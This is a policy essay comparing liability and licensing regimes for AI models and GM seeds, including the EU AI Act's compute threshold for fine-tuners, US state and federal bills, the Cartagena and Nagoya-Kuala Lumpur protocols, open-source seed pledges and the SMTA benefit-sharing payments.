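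Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Later state laws have required less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. According to the California Senate District 11 office of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, California passed SB 53 in 2025 and New York followed with the RAISE Act. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety auditors.

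Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute goes well beyond SB 1047. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models, the most capable ones, to be "abnormally dangerous". The law already uses this category for activities such as blasting, where the person responsible pays for the damage even if they took every care. The institute's summary of the bill limits this strict liability to catastrophic harm. All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. This would largely solve the problem of modifiers who cannot pay. It would also make a careful originator pay as much as a careless one, so testing would benefit a developer only by reducing disasters.

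Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a debate in Congress over a milder "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are preparing the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Targeted News Service reports that they published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Critics say that the Act would require permission to publish a model and would make developers liable for later fine-tuned versions.

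The sponsors describe something less strict than a rule that every developer must wait for approval. In their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy adds that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders should check it.

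The difference is smaller for open weights, though. The government could order a company to switch off a closed model after release, but officials who feared an open-weight model would have to act before it came out. The developer of a very capable open-weight model might therefore want assurance from officials before releasing it.

Something like this already happens without a statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released the model more widely after the administration approved in July 2026.

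The sponsors' announcement gives less support to the claim about fine-tuned versions. A civil penalty punishes a company for breaking its own duties under the Act, such as failing to adopt a safety framework. Making the company answer for a stranger's fine-tuned version would require extending those duties to derivatives, as SB 1047 did, or giving victims a right to sue. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office mentioned neither in November. But Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. If a state passed the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, developers would face much of what the critics fear, though under state law.

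### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a narrower duty to test models before release. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Capable open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, so he wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

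Under this proposal, tests rather than prior assumptions would determine whether a particular open model is too risky. Amodei doubts the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and is worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to agree to it. The statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails.

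Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), doubts that the proposal is as neutral as it sounds. He accepts that safety testing is important but warns that a legal mandate can turn it into box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. He argues that attempts to vet technologies in advance have tended to work badly and to leave the market to foreign competitors. Axios reports that the Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others also see a danger of regulatory capture, where established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out.

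Amodei's statement also calls for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, and Masnick's best point is against this proposal. If tests can detect dangerous capabilities, they will detect them however the developer obtained them. A crackdown would then add nothing to safety, while protecting companies like Anthropic from cheaper competition. But Amodei's main reason for the crackdown is that distillation lets China build better models than its chip supply would otherwise allow. This argument is about national power and has little to do with who should answer for a modified model.

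Masnick's criticism is less convincing on testing. The exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers, although a start-up that reached the threshold would find the tests harder to afford than Anthropic would. Masnick also argues that people find and patch flaws faster in open software, but a patch protects only those who install it, and someone who wants a model without refusals won't install it.

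Safety advocates, by contrast, have attacked Anthropic for proposing rules that are too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim adds that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. If so, it would undercut the principle in Amodei's statement, because a test before release protects people only if somebody can act on a bad result.

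### Is a model like any other tool?

Opponents of originator responsibility often say that nobody sues the company that made a burglar's crowbar. The law gives them considerable support. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), a shooting survivor and relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that gun makers had marketed and distributed their products carelessly. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the plaintiffs no duty to take such care, because too many people stood between the manufacturer and the shooting, and the plaintiffs had not shown that different marketing would have prevented it.

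The comparison holds for most everyday misuse of AI. Someone who writes a fraudulent email with an open-weight model could have written it with a closed one, or without any model, and the developer can't separate that user from millions of honest ones. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes similar allowances in its definition of catastrophic risk. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

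It holds less well when the model supplies the skill for the crime. A capable model can find a weakness in a computer network and write the code to exploit it, while a crowbar gives its owner no knowledge of how to break in and does no part of the burglary on its own. AI developers also train their models to refuse misuse, which toolmakers can't do with a crowbar, and that training shows that the developers have foreseen the misuse and consider it worth preventing. The judges in *Hamilton* noted that a duty to control other people's conduct can arise when the defendant is in the best position to protect against the harm. They didn't think gun makers were in that position, but there is a stronger case that an AI developer deciding whether to release a model is.

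The crowbar argument also depends on there being a criminal to blame. Seed companies have paid settlements over GM traits that spread without anyone intending harm, and a well-meaning company can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary customer-service conversations. If that model then gives a distressed customer dangerous advice, nobody has committed a crime, and the dispute is about whether the originator should have warned that fine-tuning could do this and whether the company should have tested the model before customers used it.

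## The view that law should divide the duties along the chain

When a company accidentally weakens a model's refusals, complaints against both the company and the originator may be fair. Supporters of divided duties want the law to settle in advance what each must do, so that a court doesn't have to choose between them after someone gets hurt.

The main argument for dividing the duties is that no single party has both the knowledge and the control needed to keep safeguards intact. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a modifier may know too little about the original model to tell how a change has affected it, while an originator can't predict every change that others will make. It therefore makes sense for the originator to test and document what the model can do, for the distributor to pass on the documents, and for the modifier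 to test the effect of the change. Users can follow the instructions and report accidents.

Law already divides duties along the chain in other industries. Williams and colleagues describe EU food law, under which every business must be able to name who supplied a product and who received it next, so officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. Anyone who fits a new kind of winglet to a certified aircraft must first test how it affects the whole plane and obtain a separate certificate for the change. Regulators ask much less for minor changes, but may require a completely new certificate for a fundamental redesign.

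An aircraft modifier has to go to the regulator, because an airline can't use an uncertified plane. Nobody needs a certificate to save seed or download weights. A law that divides duties for seeds or models therefore has to define which changes make the modifier responsible, and somebody has to notice when those changes happen. Too low a threshold would make thousands of farmers and students do paperwork for harmless changes, while too high a threshold might leave nobody with a duty to check a dangerous copy.

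### Consent before a GM crop crosses a border

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, adopted in 2000, is the main treaty on the safety of traded GM crops. It covers living modified organisms, which are living things, such as GM seed, with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology.

Suppose a company wants to make the first shipment of a GM maize variety to Kenya for planting. The company or its government must notify Kenya's biosafety authority in writing, describing the parent organisms, the new trait and any existing risk assessment. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and normally 270 days to decide. It can approve the maize, attach conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. If the authority doesn't answer, the company may not treat the silence as consent.

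Kenya must base its decision on a risk assessment. Assessors identify how the maize might harm other species or human health, estimate how likely and how serious each effect is, and consider whether it can be managed. Kenya may require the exporter to carry out and pay for the assessment, and may refuse the maize even if the evidence of harm is uncertain. Governments must also try to ensure that a new organism is observed for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time before it is used. No comparable requirement exists for models, which can pass through several generations in the time Kenya has to respond to a notification.

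The exporter therefore supplies the evidence, and the importing government decides and sets the conditions, which might include planting refuges. Only the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment needs that government's consent. Countries that approve GM grain for food or animal feed only have to notify the others through a shared database, and organisms for use in a closed laboratory don't need consent. Once the maize is in Kenyan fields, national law governs what farmers do with it. A local variety that picks up the trait through stray pollen is still a living modified organism under the treaty, so it remains regulated. But the farmer who grows it has no reason to contact the authority, and probably doesn't know the trait is there.

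The system also depends on having enough officials. In their latest answers, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *CPB – Fifth National Report*, 64 of 149 governments said they had fully introduced the national measures the treaty requires. Of the 136 that had qualified staff, 84 said they had too few. Among governments with a national budget for biosafety, 63 called it inadequate and 38, none of them African, called it adequate. The Eastern Cape village shows what can happen even in a country with permits, labels and licence agreements if nobody checks on them at the shop.

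### Who counts as an operator

The United Nations' *Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2010) addresses who should repair the damage if an approved crop harms wild plants or animals, which consent procedures don't settle. It places duties on an "operator", meaning "any person in direct or indirect control" of the organism. Depending on each country's law, that can include the permit holder, developer, producer, importer, carrier or whoever put the organism on the market.

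The list is open-ended, so one country could also include a breeder who crosses the trait into a new variety, while another could hold only the permit holder responsible. The originator, the distributor and the modifier can therefore each count as an operator under the treaty. This flexibility probably made agreement easier, but it postponed the decision about who should pay.

If damage occurs, the operator must tell the national authority immediately, evaluate the damage and take "response measures", such as containing the organism or restoring what it harmed, preferably to its earlier condition. The authority identifies the operator who caused the damage and decides what that operator must do. If the operator does nothing, the authority can do the work itself and claim the cost from the operator. The operator must also act if damage hasn't happened yet but is sufficiently likely.

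Mexico, for example, belongs to the treaty and has wild relatives of maize. If a trait from imported maize began to displace them, Mexican law could make the importer act first, even if a local breeder had spread the trait. The treaty doesn't limit any right the importer has to recover money from the breeder afterwards. This arrangement would help when officials can't trace the modifier, because someone they can find would have to contain the damage while the dispute over blame continued.

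However, the treaty covers only significant, measurable harm to biological diversity from organisms that have their origin in a movement across a border. A grower who loses a contract for non-GM maize has to rely on ordinary national law. Countries can add any exemptions they like, set time limits and cap the costs that an authority may recover. They can also choose whether civil liability depends on fault.

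Membership is limited too. The treaty took effect in March 2018, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 55 parties, against 173 for the Cartagena Protocol. Malta was the most recent to join, in June 2025. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all exporters of GM crops, belong to neither treaty. Brazil, China, South Africa and Bangladesh have joined only the Cartagena Protocol, so the liability treaty doesn't apply to the maize in South Africa's Eastern Cape or the insect-resistant aubergine in Bangladesh.

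The treaty's parties have not agreed on who counts as the "operator". The Convention on Biological Diversity's progress report, *Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2022), covers 44 of the 49 parties at the time. Of the 36 with laws requiring a response to damage or likely damage, 31 had defined "operator", and each role on the treaty's list appeared in a similar share of their definitions. The other five required a response without defining who had to make it.

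Only 13 parties had rules to ensure that money would be available. A study summarized in the Convention on Biological Diversity report found insurers very reluctant to cover this kind of damage because they have too little data on how likely or how large it might be. The study suggests companies could pool the risk instead. Members of a pool pay when damage occurs, so each has a reason to watch what the others do. Such a pool is plausible for a few large seed companies, but much less so for smallholders or thousands of people fine-tuning models.

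There is little sign that any authority has used the treaty's main power, which is to order an operator to prevent or repair damage. The 2022 report describes laws and authorities, but no case of such an order. Nine governments said their courts had recognised civil liability for damage from living modified organisms, but that is separate from an authority's power to order action. The indicators in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* measure how many countries have joined the liability treaty, passed the necessary measures and reported on them, but not how much damage was prevented or repaired. The lack of cases could mean that no serious damage has happened, or that authorities aren't looking for it. Either way, the treaty is good evidence that governments can agree on a list of parties who could be held responsible,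 but it offers almost no evidence about whether dividing the duties keeps safeguards intact.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more specific about who must do what. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

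Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

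Open-source developers get only a partial exemption. If anyone may freely use, change and share a model, and its weights and basic technical details are public, the provider doesn't have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk, so the original developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same safety duties as the makers of closed ones.

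The exemption also depends on the licence. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission refused it to models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, or require very large companies to obtain a separate licence. The Commission accepted narrow restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights, so a developer can forbid some dangerous uses without losing the exemption. One weakness is that the exemption waives documentation partly meant to explain a model's limits to the companies that adapt it, and they may need that explanation just as much when the weights are free.

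The Act places other duties further along the chain. A company that builds a high-risk product, such as software for choosing job applicants, must manage its risks and document it. An employer that uses the software must follow the instructions and have people supervise it. Anyone else who puts their own name on the product, substantially modifies it or puts a harmless product to a high-risk use takes over the builder's duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. A site that merely hosts model weights has no comparable set of duties. Under the guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it to a repository, not the repository itself.

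An originator can also shift the duties to a downstream company by clearly excluding the European market in its terms. If a company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It would have to document, and perhaps test, a model it didn't train.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 helps providers comply with these rules. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks, because developers can hardly monitor misuse after release. Telling users about the risks is similar to the duty to warn in the meat-grinder case, except that the warning is part of a regulatory system and doesn't depend on an injured person suing.

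### A third of the original compute

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a fine-tuner normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing operations used to train the original. New providers have to document only the modification, but if the original is a systemic-risk model, they also take on the safety duties.

A standard estimate shows how high the line is. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.)

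Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all in use, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above 10^25, so the law presumes systemic risk and the open-source exemption doesn't apply. A third of the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning the model on one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, of examples in which it answers dangerous requests takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 2.4 × 10^18 operations, five million times less than the one-third threshold.

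| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| One third of the original compute | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Alternative line, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute | About 1.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 1 million | 2.4 × 10^18 |

The alternative line in the table is a third of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and the small fine-tune still uses less than a millionth of the compute needed to reach it. The Commission could not plausibly close this gap by adjusting the line, because a line low enough to catch a fine-tune on a million tokens would also catch nearly everyone who adapts a model for a law firm or a hospital.

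The person who removed the refusals therefore has no duty under the Act's model rules to test the new version or tell anyone about it. The original provider must consider in advance what people might do with its model, but it can't test a version it has never seen. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a high compute threshold for fine-tuners, but it made the original company responsible for versions below the threshold. Under the European rule, possibly nobody has to test the modified version unless someone builds it into a regulated product.

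The rule's main advantage is that it exempts almost all modifiers. A few months before the guidelines appeared, Williams and colleagues reported that the EU's AI Office expected the rule to cover very few of them. A compute threshold is also easier to check than a general duty to avoid unacceptable risk. The rule uses compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, so a very large modification may create what is effectively a new model.

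But compute is a weak guide even to how a modification changes a model's capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier can also evade a compute threshold fairly easily by stopping just below it.

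### Testing what the modifier knew

In the same paper, Williams and colleagues set out three policies that governments could combine. One is to place duties directly on modifiers, such as registering, testing the changed model and reporting accidents. This would let officials act against a dangerous modification themselves. But there are thousands of modifiers, compliance would be hardest for the smallest, and some would ignore the rules because they didn't expect to be caught.

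Governments could instead require originators to prepare for modification. An originator could test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model, leave a margin of safety for likely improvements and state which changes are dangerous. The originator of a closed model could also check the identity of anyone who wants to fine-tune it and cut off those who misuse it. Many of these measures are impractical for open weights, as the paper acknowledges. A company could also avoid rules that apply only to originators by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is not allowed to do itself.

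The remaining policy is to add no regulation, and either issue voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers. Negligence law can cover dangers that nobody thought to write into a rule, but it develops slowly, and a victim may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. Voluntary guidance is quick and cheap to issue, but modifiers can ignore it.

Williams and colleagues favour issuing guidance now and, whenever governments regulate originators, requiring them to consider modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modified models keep causing harm. They also sketch a test for which modifiers to regulate that depends much less on compute. It would apply only if the law already regulates the original model. A modifier would then have duties if they intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons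 to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk.

Such a modifier would have to register, explain the change and its purpose, and show either that the change doesn't raise the risk too far or that other measures control the risk. A model could be exempt if its originator has shown that it can't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. These duties would apply to our million-token fine-tune, but normally not to a hospital that adapted the same model without changing its refusals.

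This is a much better threshold than a third of the original compute, because it depends on what happened to the safeguard. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", because a company that never tests its fine-tuned model won't learn that the refusals have weakened, and might escape duties that a more careful company has to meet. The originator could help by warning in the model's documentation that a particular kind of fine-tuning could create an unacceptable risk. A company that did it anyway would then have reason to know. The rule would still depend on people who deliberately strip out refusals registering themselves, and few will. But it would give a regulator grounds to act against those it can identify, without first proving that their model hurt someone.

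### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation after an injury, divides the duties differently. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

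Where product-safety law already defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computing doesn't matter, so a company that fine-tunes a model on a million tokens could be far below the AI Act's computing threshold and still be liable as a manufacturer.

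The condition about foresight could have an awkward effect, because the AI Act pushes the originator of a powerful model to think about how people might modify it. If the originator foresees in its risk assessment that fine-tuning will weaken the model's refusals, the company that does the fine-tuning could argue that the change wasn't substantial. A court might well answer that foreseeing a danger is different from designing a product for it, but the wording allows the argument.

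The original manufacturer can remain liable after someone else modifies its product, unless it shows that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its control. The modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part the change didn't affect. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A distributor is also liable if the victim asks it to identify a responsible company or its own supplier and it doesn't do so within a month. This gives every seller a reason to keep the records that food businesses already keep.

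The directive covers both software and seeds, at least in principle. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, and it also covers movable goods in general, which include seed. In 1999, after the mad cow disease crisis, the EU removed an earlier option to exempt unprocessed farm products. Substantial modification matters less for seeds than for software, because a farmer who grows and sells a new generation is probably already the manufacturer of a new product.

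Few of the harms in this field would qualify. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A customer injured after following a chatbot's advice might have a case, but a commercial grower who lost a non-GM contract because of stray pollen would not. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who publishes a model without safeguards as a hobby would probably be exempt. A court would have to decide whether a company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its cloud services is acting commercially, and whether weights on their own count as software.

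### The American exemption

The testing framework that the United States introduced in August 2026 exempts American open models, according to The Wall Street Journal. In Europe, by contrast, a powerful model loses its exemption because of its capabilities, even if its developer shares it freely. The American framework relieves the originator without giving the modifier a corresponding duty. Unless Congress passes something like the draft SAFE AI Act, any such duty would have to come from state law or ordinary negligence claims.

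There is a reasonable case for sparing American open models a burden that might send their users to Chinese ones. But the originator's nationality doesn't affect how easily somebody can remove a model's refusals, and even many supporters of open weights accept a duty to test before release. An American model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk must still undergo European testing if its developer offers it in Europe, so some exempt models will get tested anyway. A developer can avoid this by excluding Europe in its licence, although people there could still download the weights from somebody else.

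Nationality is also hard to determine once people modify one another's models. If a Californian company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen and publishes the result, officials have to decide whether it is an American model. It would almost certainly still be Alibaba's under the European compute test.

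## The view that conditions should travel with every copy, and whether they do

To determine whose model a fine-tuned Qwen is, officials have to reconstruct its history. Supporters of pass-on conditions would avoid the question by attaching the duties to each copy. Anyone holding the seed or the weights would have the same freedoms and duties as the first recipient, however many people had handled the copy before.

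A small breeder or laboratory can write conditions into its next release without waiting for a legislature to define an "operator" or pick a computing threshold, and anyone who dislikes the terms can decline the material. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed licences of this kind for AI, as one tool among several. The versions now called OpenRAIL (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License) let anyone use, change and share a model as long as they pass on a list of forbidden uses.

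The idea comes from free software. Richard Stallman's GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone change and share a program, but requires anyone who shares a changed version to use the same licence, a condition known as "copyleft".

### Where the chain can break

Suppose a university gives wheat to a breeder under a pass-on licence, and the breeder gives some to a neighbour without mentioning the terms. The university can sue the breeder for breach of contract, but not the neighbour, who never agreed to the terms.

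Copyright closes this gap for software. The neighbour would need permission to copy a program, and only the licence gives it, so ignoring the licence's conditions is infringement. Courts do enforce such conditions. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 Milan ruling that a company lost a permissive licence altogether when it broke the terms, so its commercial distribution infringed copyright.

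Copyright does not cover seed, and people who want seed to stay free generally refuse to patent it, so they have to rely on contracts or conscience. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers a computer calculates during training. If it doesn't, a model licence is only a contract and has the same weakness as the university's.

### A pledge on the seed packet

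Breeders, farmers and campaigners in the United States founded the Open Source Seed Initiative (OSSI) in 2012 and first drafted a legal licence modelled on copyleft. Luby and Goldman (2016), in *Freeing Crop Genetics through the Open Source Seed Initiative*, report that breeders and seed companies found the eight-page licence too cumbersome to use. OSSI replaced it with a two-sentence pledge. Recipients may use the seed however they choose. In return, they promise not to use patents or other means to restrict what others do with the seed or its descendants, and to include the pledge whenever they pass on either.

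The pledge is not legally binding. Luby and Goldman call it a social mechanism, which depends on reputation and a sense of belonging. Breeders who use or submit pledged seed are identifiable, as *Digitising biopiracy?* points out, so their peers can at least shame them for breaking the pledge. The pledge may also deter large companies, whose lawyers prefer to avoid breeding material with uncertain ownership.

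OSSI's list grew from just over 250 varieties in 2016 to more than 550 by 2025. According to *Open Source Seed, a Revolution in Breeding*, OSSI's founders hoped the pool would keep growing until companies that wanted patents had little left to breed from. The growth shows that breeders will adopt a pledge, but not whether later recipients keep it, because OSSI lists varieties and sellers but not breaches.

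### Licences in Germany and Argentina

The German non-profit Agrecol weighed the same choice and chose a licence, because people can withdraw or ignore a pledge. In *The Open Source Seed Licence*, Kotschi and Horneburg (2018) describe the licence as creating an endless chain of contracts in which each recipient becomes the next licensor. A small bag of seed must carry a short version of the terms and a reference to the full text online. With larger quantities, the sender must enclose a copy of the licence and explicitly tell the recipient about it. Agrecol released the first two varieties, a tomato called Sunviva and a spring wheat, in April 2017, and had licensed seven by late 2018.

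The licence gives Agrecol the right to pursue a breach anywhere in the chain, much as the SMTA does for FAO. European breeders also have to document the material they use, under rules that implement the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. A breeder who claimed exclusive rights over a descendant of Sunviva would therefore probably leave written evidence. Otherwise, Kotschi and Horneburg leave monitoring to the users. A gardener who gives a neighbour Sunviva seed without mentioning the terms breaks the chain, and nobody is likely to find out.

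Bioleft, in Argentina, wrote three versions of its licence. All keep the seed free for breeding and for the recipient's own use, but two forbid multiplying it for sale. Those two suit public breeders who need exclusive rights to fund their work, and farmers who breed seed but don't want strangers selling it. The Italian network Rete Semi Rurali prefers a pledge like OSSI's and uses it for deliberately mixed populations of wheat and barley.

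The Seed Savers Network in Kenya, with about 58,000 members, and MASIPAG in the Philippines, which reaches more than 40,000 farmers, support the same principles. By 2025 neither had adopted a pledge or a licence, and both were still considering which would suit so many members. Most smallholders exchange seed through systems that are much more like these networks than like OSSI's group of about 50 breeders, so formal pass-on terms remain largely untested where they would be hardest to maintain.

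### Freedom terms leave little room for a safety duty

Neither the OSSI pledge nor the German licence contains a biosafety duty, and the extra terms in Bioleft's licences concern only commercial sale. The pledge and the German licence may even make it harder to add such a duty. If a breeder put an insect-resistance trait into a pledged maize and asked every grower to plant a refuge, a grower could object that the pledge forbids restricting the use of the seed by "other means". The German licence prohibits any limitation beyond the duty to pass on the same freedoms. Software has the same problem. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* notes that nobody can add use restrictions to code first released under version 3 of the GPL. An originator who wants both freedom and a safety duty has to write the duty into the terms from the start.

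Under the SMTA, each new contract repeats the recipient's duty to obey biosafety law, but that law applies anyway. Companies have imposed stricter duties, as in the grower agreements for StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators had not approved for human food. But those agreements were with paying customers, not an open-ended chain of recipients.

Breaches of German-style licences are also easier to detect than breaches of safety terms would be, because a company that wants to privatise open seed normally has to apply publicly for a patent or a breeder's right. A farmer who skips a refuge, or a developer who skips a safety test, doesn't have to file anything. Even a perfect record for open-source seed would therefore be weak evidence that a safety duty could be passed on with every copy.

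### What users have paid under the SMTA

The best-documented condition attached to shared seed is the SMTA's duty to pay. A recipient who sells a new product containing material from the shared pool owes 0.77% of the product's gross sales, or $77,000 on $10 million, if it restricts others from using the product for research and breeding. The recipient can instead pay 0.5% of its sales of all products of that crop, whether or not they contain treaty material.

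The second option has a lower rate but usually covers more sales. A company that sells $10 million of restricted lettuce containing treaty material and $10 million of other lettuce would owe $77,000 under the first option and $100,000 under the second. The second is cheaper only if restricted products make up more than about 65% of sales (0.5 ÷ 0.77).

The money goes into a fund that supports projects on crop diversity. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists everything the fund received from its start to 16 May 2025.

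| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary payments by governments and the European Commission | $33,118,873 | 90% |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | $1,500,000 | 4.1% |
| Voluntary payments by the seed industry | $1,401,929 | 3.8% |
| Payments by users of the shared material | $824,680 | 2.2% |
| Other | $7,952 | 0.02% |

Only six users had paid, and one of them, the vegetable seed company Nunhems, supplied $732,301, or 89% of the total. If every payment had been at the 0.77% rate, the total would correspond to about $107 million of sales since the SMTA was adopted in 2006. Providers reported more than 116,000 contracts over roughly the same period.

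Low payments are not evidence that companies are cheating unless somebody can show that more was due. Some may be cheating, since providers don't have to track what happens to each sample and a seed company knows much more about its own breeding than FAO does.

Breeders can owe nothing under the 0.77% rule without cheating, because payment is triggered only when others are restricted from breeding with a variety. A patent can impose that restriction, but ordinary plant variety protection, as Luby and Goldman explain for the United States, leaves other breeders free to breed from the variety. A company that relies on plant variety protection can therefore sell a successful new wheat and owe nothing. Public breeders who release their varieties freely owe nothing either.

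Slow breeding is a good explanation for the early years, because a new variety can take a decade or more to reach the market, but it is much less convincing nearly two decades after the SMTA's adoption. Companies may also be legally avoiding treaty material by breeding from their own collections or from varieties already on sale. The narrow trigger is probably the most important cause, since it exempts many successful products by design, but the available figures can't separate legal avoidance from evasion.

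### The failed reform in Lima

The treaty's members had been trying to raise these payments since 2013. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025) describes how the attempt ended in Lima in November 2025, after 14 working-group meetings. Most developing countries wanted every user to take out a subscription, while many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for access to single samples. The two sides also disagreed about adding more crops to the pool and about payment for digital sequence data, which let a company use a plant's genetic information without ordering seed.

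On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed adopting a revised SMTA and leaving the payment rates for the next session. Developing countries objected that they had received a complex legal text late, in English only, after closed-door talks. The United States would not continue the process unless members adopted the revised SMTA. Members took note of the proposal but did not adopt it, and the existing terms remain in force.

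A subscription could have made the duty much easier to enforce. If a company pays on all its sales of a crop, nobody has to prove that a particular lettuce descends from a particular sample. The present 0.5% option works this way, but companies don't have to choose it.

A smaller decision in Lima may matter as much for enforcement. Morocco proposed that the treaty's secretariat gather the information that providers hold on their SMTAs and share it confidentially with the Governing Body. Canada objected, and the members deleted the request. FAO has the legal standing to pursue a recipient who doesn't pay, which no one has under the OSSI pledge, but it needs to know who the recipients are.

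### Use restrictions in AI licences

Licences for AI models come closer to imposing a safety duty that travels with every copy. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compares seven sets of terms, including OpenRAIL licences and the licences for Meta's Llama 2 and Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi. All restrict harmful uses, and most place conditions on modified versions. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

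The restrictions are similar across licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found bans on harassment in the Llama, Gemma and BigScience licences. They also ran a website where developers could build a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People created 308 licences in 14 months, many of them for source code and finished applications as well as models. Developers clearly want such terms, but the clauses mainly forbid uses, such as spreading malware or deceiving people. They don't generally require someone who fine-tunes a model to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests, so a careless modifier can comply with every clause and still weaken that safeguard.

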